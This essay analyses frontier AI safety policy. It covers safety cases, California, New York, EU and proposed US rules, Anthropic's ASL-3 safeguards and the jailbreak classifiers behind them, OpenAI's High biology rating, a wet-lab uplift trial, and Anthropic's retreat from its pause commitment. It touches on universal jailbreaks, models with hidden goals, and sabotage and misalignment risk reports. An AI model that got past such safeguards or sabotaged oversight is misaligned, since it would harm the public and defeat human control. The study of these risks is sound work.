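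Someone can write a safety case in good faith and still get it wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues share some of this worry, but reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

Clymer and colleagues suggested a different remedy, in which reviewers read a "risk case" against the system alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Whatever the format, an opponent with access to the same evidence would make the LeCun test easier to pass, because a safety-case author who dismissed the risks would have to answer someone who took them seriously.

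### Who judges the case

Companies have been clearer about who decides whether safeguards are enough than about the standard for deciding. Ten of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored at least 50 percent for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who can also decide without one. At Anthropic, the decision rested with the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

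Much depends on the staff who prepare the evidence, and outsiders can't always tell who they are. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained.

Of the twelve companies, only OpenAI and G42 described any outside verification that their safeguards against misuse were sufficient, and both kept it optional. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

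This may soon change in the United States. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. By the same date, each must also announce a timetable for technical safety controls and form an internal team to monitor its models, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

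These pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will also write the standards themselves, and may do so up to a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. An auditor can find that a company has broken its own standard, which outsiders cannot do today, but has no agreed basis for finding that the standard was too low.

### What the law requires

Christiano argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that company policies would make good regulation easier, partly by giving lawmakers information about existing practice. The laws passed since draw on those policies but differ in how far they set their own standard.

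California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also explain how they apply safeguards, and how they review whether these are adequate before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't list safeguards or define "adequate", so a developer could satisfy it with a framework that sets a low standard, as long as it met that standard and made no misleading statements about the risk. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the fine of up to $1 million per violation gives a company little reason to be precise.

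New York came closer to setting a standard. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Courts often decide what is unreasonable, so judges could in time have defined the term. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The signed version requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, creates a state office to oversee the developers, and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

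The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a company can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice. Along with their risk tiers, signatories must give the EU's AI Office their criteria for acceptable risk. Before releasing a model, they must also send the office a report explaining why they judge the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The Code is most specific about protecting a model's weights, for which it lists security measures. For misuse and loss of control, it gives examples of safeguards and leaves the choice to the company.

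In effect, the Code requires companies to make a convincing case to a public body. A company still proposes the standard, but it has to defend that standard to officials. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. These powers largely pass the LeCun test, if the AI Office has enough expert staff to recognize a bad argument.

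### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which has become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ over who does the testing and whether the government sets a standard.

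| | Who tests the model | What it must satisfy before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards, though the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | A regulator's approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy; discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government |

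All three would take the final decision away from the company, which addresses the worst failure in the LeCun test. Even if a company's leaders thought the risks were nonsense, a regulator could still refuse permission. Under the MONITOR Act, nobody could release an advanced model without approval, so the developer would bear the burden of proof from the start, much as Miotti and Wasil had wanted.

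The bills do less to settle the standard. Only the SAFE AI Act would have the government write binding safety standards for models, and officials would face the same scientific gaps as the companies. They could set pass marks for filters and security fairly soon. For a model that might have hidden goals, they would probably have to ask for a convincing case that it is safe and use their discretion in judging it. It is still better for a regulator to have that discretion than the seller, but developers would have trouble predicting the regulator's decisions, and a future administration could be more lenient without changing the law.

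Leading companies have also made proposals, including a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated and Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. The Next Web reported that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would then carry the burden of proof even after a model had crossed a tripwire, whereas defenders of if-then commitments had said the burden should pass to the developer at that point.

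OpenAI offered principles for shared standards on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. One is that progress beyond each new capability threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because the principle places the burden of proof on the developer at every threshold. But Downes has a point about the missing standard. OpenAI suggests measuring progress in capability by perplexity, a metric of how well a model predicts text. That would help to define the "if", but "sufficient" is as undefined as "dependable" was in 2023.

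The SAFE AI Act has one provision that doesn't depend on knowing which safeguards are enough. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

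Their main worry is that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The bill also has only one Republican backer so far. If it passed, a limit on capability growth could make capability tests more useful as warnings. In the earlier example, safeguards against a danger took 18 months to build, but the test gave only six months' notice. Slowing capability growth to a third of its expected pace would extend that notice to 18 months, although a regulator would still have to judge whether the safeguards worked.

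## Where the safeguards were defined: the biological weapons thresholds

The biological weapons thresholds are the fairest test of the defense because Anthropic and OpenAI had both described the required safeguards before any model needed them. Between May and July 2025, each company decided it could no longer rule out the danger and turned its safeguards on. Neither had proof that its model was dangerous, and a large laboratory trial, whose results came out in February 2026, did not provide any.

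### The ASL-3 standards

Anthropic's threshold in 2025 was "the ability to significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a background could be, for instance, an undergraduate science degree. The matching ASL-3 safeguards are a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes the text of both.

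To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic has to show that its measures make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". It must:

- map the ways in which someone could misuse the model to cause a catastrophe;
- build several layers of defense, so that one can catch what another misses;
- show through red teaming that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently;
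- find and fix breaches promptly;
- state in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range, and review it regularly;
- place equally strong controls on trusted users who get a less restricted model;
- meet the same criteria when another company hosts the model.

The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers attacks by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It leaves out attacks by governments that target Anthropic specifically, on the reasoning that a model at this level would not add much to the harm they can already do. It also leaves out attacks by employees who can access the systems that run the weights. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its staff for security.

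These criteria are much more specific than a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards, but they set no threshold for passing. According to a footnote, the red-teaming criterion does not specify the number of hours, the testers' level of access or the required score, partly because the right score depends on how quickly the company can detect and repair a breach. Anthropic's staff therefore knew what to build but had to judge for themselves whether the safeguards were sufficient.

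### Why Anthropic could not rule the capability out

Anthropic published a report, called a system card, alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It divides the company's tests into "rule-out" and "rule-in" evaluations. A model that does badly on a rule-out test clearly lacks the capability being tested. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has the capability, and usually requires a trial with human participants.

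The most telling result came from an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4 had multiplied the score by 2.53 and Sonnet 4 by 1.70.

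Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 fell below the lower threshold, but Anthropic said the result was too close to rule the capability out. That was a reasonable reading of such a small trial. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points on both averages, and the uplift would have reached 2.8 times if the internet group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25.

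The upper line was less useful. With the internet group at 25 percent, even perfect plans from everyone who used Claude would have produced an uplift of only 4 times, which is below the line. Anthropic also gave an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. No model could have reached that either if it means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, though a better model could have if it means a score of 80 percent. On the first reading, a low result could have reassured Anthropic, but no result could have shown that the model was over either line.

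The other biology tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Long virology tasks, several attempts allowed | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% on one task, 72% on the other |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above the line, like its predecessor |
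| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
| Getting past the screening of DNA orders | A workable design that evades several screening methods | No design both worked and evaded screening |

Opus 4 exceeded the rule-in threshold on one virology task but did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions. Deloitte's red-teamers spent three days with the model and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process. They also found critical errors that would have caused many real attackers to fail.

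Anthropic's policy had a rule for mixed evidence like this. When Anthropic announced the safeguards, it explained that a model needs the higher standard if it reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, while saying that it did not know whether the model required those protections and that it might remove them if further testing showed they were unnecessary. Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower level.

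### What Anthropic switched on

The work began before anyone tested Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous model, was below the threshold but had improved on some of the biology tests. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if the company had not established that they were necessary, because it wanted time to find faults in them.

The main addition was the classifiers that screen requests and answers. Anthropic described three kinds of conversation: those it would prohibit, those that might be legitimate but came close to the danger, and those that were clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

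Anthropic aimed the safeguards at "universal jailbreaks", techniques that reliably get past all of a model's defenses. It reasoned that somebody trying to make a weapon would need detailed help over a long period, so one leaked fact that anyone can look up matters much less. Slower monitoring systems check conversations afterward, and contractors watch for jailbreaks in public forums and on black markets. When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it generates variations and retrains the classifiers on them, which it expects to take days or weeks.

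Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. For example, anyone who needs access to the weights must get a second person's approval. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, this limit would slow a thief's copying and make the theft easier to catch. By then, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the range it had set.

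The filters' resistance to jailbreaks is harder to establish. Anthropic says its bounty program and other red teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it found ways to fix them. Outsiders did much of this testing, but Anthropic ran the program, reported the results, and judged for itself that the safeguards met the standard. A bounty also rewards people for finding holes without measuring how many remain. An independent estimate would need testers who can choose their own methods and publish what they find, and no company in SaferAI's study had promised to allow that.

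### OpenAI's High rating

On June 18, 2025, OpenAI said it expected coming models to reach the High level in biology. In OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company promised not to release such a model until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, "We basically need, like, near perfection." He said filters that stopped 99 percent of harmful uses, or even missed only one in 100,000, would not be sufficient.

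OpenAI's safeguards resembled Anthropic's. The company trained its models to refuse plainly harmful requests and to answer ambiguous ones in general terms, without step-by-step instructions or help with laboratory problems. Monitors block suspicious answers and can pass a case to human reviewers, who may suspend the account or, in extreme cases, tell the police. Red-teaming was difficult because few people know both how to break safeguards and enough biology to tell whether an answer is dangerous, so OpenAI paired red-teamers with biologists for the most sophisticated tests. It had already installed early versions of these safeguards on o3, a model below the High level, and used the experience to improve its filters and human reviews.

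The forecast came true 29 days later, on July 17, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for a user, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and calls the decision precautionary. The tests could have understated the model's abilities, because better prompting or further training might have drawn out more than the testers saw. They could also have overstated them, because the model might have looked up the answers on the web.

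Fortune (2025) reported that this was OpenAI's first product with the rating, and said the rating meant the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had claimed only that it could not rule this out. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI used the same label for dangers it had confirmed and dangers it could not rule out.

The rating soon became routine. OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5's reasoning model, including the admission about evidence. In May 2026, it extended the rating to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first model in its quick, everyday series to get it. By August, OpenAI was treating new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in biology, in an update that also gave free users a new default model.

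Anthropic's wording has also become stronger, moving from "cannot rule out" for Opus 4 to "likely" a year later. A summary of its spring 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 2*, records that the model had probably crossed the lower of the company's two current biological and chemical thresholds, and that Anthropic had applied safeguards. The model had not crossed the higher threshold.

### From written plans to the laboratory

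Building a biological weapon takes laboratory skill as well as a good plan, and much of that skill is difficult to put into words. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which eight people tried basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts thought. Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

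The research group Active Site ran that trial in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off.

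For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours each weekday. They practiced measuring tiny volumes of liquid, then tried to grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus and measure RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions in many viruses. Together, the tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

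The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus. Five people in the internet group (6.6 percent) and four in the AI group (5.2 percent) did so. The difference is not statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The AI group did better on some other measures. On growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and AI users were ahead at 21 of them. Pooling the results after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

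So few people finished the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the internet group's observed rate, they would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Tests on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI got about 17 percent of the answers right, compared with about 5 percent for novices without it. AI multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16. The advantage disappeared on one long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper, which suggests that AI had helped partly by leading novices to the right source.

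In the laboratory, participants had to catch the AI's mistakes. Models often gave incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA task, and novices were poorly equipped to notice. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

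A determined attacker might learn to use the models better than these volunteers did, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But an attacker would also have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and combine all the steps, none of which the trial required.

The trial is the most independent evidence here, though it was not wholly separate from the industry. Its two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication. However, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the participants began, and the funders had no authority over the design.

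### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, the month the laboratory trial's results appeared, Anthropic said it was in a "zone of ambiguity" because it could not show that the biological risk was either low or high. It added that the trial had not resolved the question, and that such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

A policy with a safety buffer should sound the alarm while the evidence is still ambiguous. If Anthropic had been able to prove in May 2025 that Opus 4 could guide a novice through making a weapon, the buffer would already have failed. In the invented example of 1,000 models, harmless models set off nearly three-quarters of the alarms.

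The design also calls for a harder test to follow the easy one, and this part worked badly. The Active Site trial was the closest yet to the demanding test Karnofsky had proposed, and its result pointed toward a lower risk. The top of its estimated range, 2.62 times, is below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had called acceptable. The two figures measure different things, since the first compares success in the lab and the second began as a standard for written plans. Still, a company that took the result at face value could have used it to argue for removing the ASL-3 safeguards from Opus 4.

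By the time the results came out, Opus 4 was no longer the relevant model. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, noted in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models had appeared while the trial was running. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. If a test takes longer than the gap between models, its results will always apply to an older model, so the uncertainty that was meant to last until the harder test can last indefinitely.

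Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check how well the quick tests predict real laboratory performance. Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. The trial took a team of four more than a year, though its $1.9 million cost was less than his figure for one well-known set of biology questions. The plan also depends on companies being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do for a model whose weights anyone can download.

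More trials would end the ambiguity only if people agreed beforehand on what the results would mean. Righetti suggests that an uplift of 15 percentage points in a future trial, for example, would be easier to interpret now that there is a baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. OpenAI lacked this kind of link between a test score and a danger in 2024, though the link rests on the judgment of people who had just mispredicted the trial's results. Before those results were known, the forecast for the central tasks was 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it.

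### What the warning achieved

The safeguards are the clearest achievement, and the timing supports Anthropic's claim that its policy drove the work on them. Righetti says that recent filters of this kind probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that had waited for the laboratory trial before starting would have had no filters ready when the results arrived in February 2026. The results would also have given it no strong reason to start, although within months of them Anthropic judged that a new model had probably crossed its threshold.

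The burden of acting on a doubtful warning was also fairly small, so a company could tolerate many false alarms. Anthropic expected the classifiers to add a moderate amount to its computing costs and to block some legitimate scientific questions, and it later called the overall cost to the company reasonable. It did not have to stop training or selling anything.

The warning had much less effect on anyone else. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, though the count evidently omits OpenAI's 2024 experiment with GPT-4. Other companies have since built similar filters, which suggests that the example had some influence, but governments did not respond to the warning by requiring them.

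Anthropic blames this partly on the ambiguity and partly on a political shift toward competitiveness and economic growth, so even a clear result might not have persuaded governments. Righetti reports that the trial surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

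## Where the safeguards were left undefined: Anthropic's higher levels

Anthropic published its first ASL-3 standard twenty months before it had to use one. For ASL-4, the next level up, it only promised to write a standard later. It never wrote a detailed one, and in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause when safeguards were missing.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic (2023) thought safety measures written for every future level at once "would almost certainly not stand the test of time", so it promised to define each level by the time its models reached the one below. This meant defining ASL-4 before training any model past the warning signs for ASL-3. But its wording was inconsistent; in one passage Anthropic promised to define the level itself, and in others only the dangerous capabilities and the tests for them.

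Anthropic set a strict default response for levels it had not yet defined. If a model came close to one, the company was to stop training until it had defined the level and put the required security in place. If a model had already gone past it, staff would lock down the weights immediately and executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The default response was close to Hubinger's idea of an explicit hole at which a company would stop.

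Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, effective March 31, 2025, removed the company's eighteen-month-old promise to define ASL-4 on time. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels, so defining one level after another would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months after removing the original promise, it activated ASL-3, by which time the ASL-4 definition would have been due.

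Anthropic had defined some of its higher thresholds by then. Version 2.1 added one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop weapons, and two for AI research. A model would reach AI R&D-4 when it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 when it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Staff therefore knew more about when they would need stronger safeguards than about what those safeguards were. GovAI notes that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, although the security standard corresponded to RAND's fourth level, which aims to protect weights from governments.

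On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out AI R&D-4, a threshold that still required it to make an affirmative case about misalignment. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both AI R&D thresholds with a single, higher one. A model would cross it by compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic would still analyze the risk of sabotage in regular reports, but it no longer had to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

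Version 3.0 also ended the commitment to pause. Anthropic promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. Security at RAND's fourth level and a strong argument that the most capable models are safe became recommendations for the whole industry. Four later revisions have kept this division between Anthropic's own commitments and its recommendations for the industry. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause, and in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

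### Karnofsky's case for dropping the pause

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year before version 3.0 came out. He defended the change at length on the day of the release, speaking for himself and not for the company.

Karnofsky first considered whether the higher levels were feasible. People at Anthropic generally understood them to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps building filters that such attackers could not get past. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect was similar. RAND had written that its fifth and highest security level was "currently not possible". He thought researchers might come to understand the danger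 from powerful models with goals of their own well, or might be left with an educated guess.

The distant goal also did little to organize anyone's work. Preparing for ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but the goals for ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract". Staff could either gamble on long shots that would probably waste their time, or improve security gradually and hope that regulation or slow progress would spare them the deadline. Karnofsky concluded that a goal drives work best when it is ambitious but achievable, and suggested that a runner gets a better time by chasing a personal record than by chasing the world record.

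His most serious reason was the policy's effect on the tests. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company, and he saw little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the capability or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

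This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a company loses F from a false alarm and M from a missed danger. On average, it does better to declare the threshold crossed whenever it thinks the chance of a real crossing is above F / (F + M). As an invented example, let M be 20. If a false alarm means adding some filters, F might be 1, and the company should act at about 5 percent. If it means stopping for years, F might be 30, and the company should wait until the chance is 60 percent. The public would suffer most of the damage from a missed danger, so it would set M much higher and want a lower cutoff than the company's.

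Karnofsky also rejected the idea that a lone pause would alert the world. Because of the zone of ambiguity, Anthropic would probably stop believing its models were safe long before it could convince anyone else they were dangerous. If it paused at that point, he expected it to look deluded and alarmist while rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. Some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but they depended on politics and how persuasive the evidence was, and he doubted he could specify them in advance.

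His job and his marriage gave him an interest in this conclusion. But the admission about pressure doesn't help Anthropic, which makes it easier to believe. It also matches Painter's earlier fear about half-hearted claims of inability.

### Reports and public goals

Karnofsky still wanted public promises to drive safety work, but he no longer thought they needed the threat of a pause. In his experience, a published goal worked mostly because everyone knew the leaders supported it. Anyone who put it at risk met resistance and might have to answer to someone senior. He gave the example of Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards. When somebody proposed changing how the filters worked, colleagues would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

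The new policy applies this idea through a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are not hard commitments. Before adding a goal, staff asked who would have to do the work and whether those people thought it was possible. The first goals included research into unconventional ways of securing the model weights, central records of all critical development work, and an in-house method that would find jailbreaks better than the hundreds of outsiders in the bounty program.

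The jailbreak goal is a fair test of the approach. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had only moderate confidence in reaching the goal by January 1, 2027, because success depended on research that might not work out. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the bounties the company had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal complete on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. So a company with a public goal can finish difficult work without the threat of a pause. But Anthropic chose a goal it thought it could reach and judged the result itself. A company could complete everything on its roadmap and still have a model that is too dangerous to use.

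That judgment belongs in the other new document, the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic describes what the models can do, which safeguards it uses, how much risk remains and why it believes the benefits justify that risk. Unlike in a safety case, Anthropic can conclude in a Risk Report that the risk is high. If it thinks risk across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because rivals are doing the same, it must explain how it compares with them and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the report.

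Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model over the AI research threshold and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions, or, since April 2026, if the Trust asks for one. Karnofsky set the general requirement at such a high level because few organizations knew how to do this kind of review, and he wanted to practice before the company was bound by the results. Anthropic started inviting reviews even when they weren't required.

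METR did several of these reviews. In March, METR (2026) thought Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of the first Risk Report's section on automated research, which it thought did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

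In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined part of the August report for METR. The review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

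The May review is the best evidence that the new arrangement can work, because an outsider who had seen the private version told the public that the company's argument was inadequate. But the policy didn't require Anthropic to act on the criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, so a reviewer can expose a weak argument but can't stop the company from accepting it.

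### Broken promises and escape clauses

Many people who had supported if-then commitments felt cheated. Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that provides infrastructure for AI safety researchers, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, like Odysseus tied to the mast. He argued that a promise to pause under some condition is not a commitment if the company can rewrite it when the condition is met. Another critic wrote that the if-then structure was the main reason many people had trusted these policies, and that some had made career decisions because of it.

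Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression. He said he had always seen the first policy as a rough version that might change beyond recognition, and was surprised that people offered so few specifics about who had promised what. Hubinger, who wrote *RSPs are pauses done right*, evidently also wrote a reply maintaining that the old text had been clear about when the company would pause. But his case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into law. He now thought that extremely unlikely, and saw the new version as a bet on transparency.

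The documents support the critics on one point. The old commitment to pause was explicit, though Karnofsky described it as "implied". In 2023 Anthropic wrote in bold type that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for their level.

Anthropic's better defense is that these policies always had escape clauses. METR's 2023 proposal included one, and in 2024 Karnofsky suggested simpler wording that would let a company drop its commitments if a developer not bound by them was close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's own clauses changed considerably over time.

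| Text | When the company may continue without the required safeguards | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, September 2023 | Competitors pose an unacceptable risk and other remedies have failed | Tell staff, the board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, version 1.0, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Consult governments and make the case publicly as far as possible |
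| Anthropic, version 2.0, October 2024 | Another developer has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Argue to the US government for regulation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Generally, unless it has a clear lead or all its close competitors have strong safeguards | Report on the risk, with extra approval if it relies on comparisons with rivals |

Under the older texts, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if others were reckless. Under the last version, it starts from weaker safeguards and promises to delay only in two unlikely situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, and it has to catch up with them.

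The clauses answer the charge only in part. A close reader of version 2.0 could see that the commitment depended on what other companies did, but a reader of version 1.0 could not. A footnote in version 1.0 stated the opposite principle, that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in Anthropic's. The company also did not invoke any of these clauses in 2026. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones overtake them, "has not yet arisen". It relied instead on its power to amend the policy, which the 2023 text had also reserved and which requires only board approval and consultation with the Trust.

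Karnofsky had considered waiting until Anthropic needed the escape clause. But he thought that a last-minute change would look worse than a principled revision, and that the old rules were distorting the company's work every day in the meantime. This is a reasonable argument for changing early, but METR's clause would have forced the company to announce a specific danger when it went ahead. The public got no such warning from a general revision made while the models still seemed safe.

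Some critics argued that a cautious developer that adopts this policy is no longer cautious in any useful sense if it keeps pace with a reckless one. Anthropic answers that it would at least do more safety research than whoever took its place. That may be true, but every company in the race can say the same about itself.

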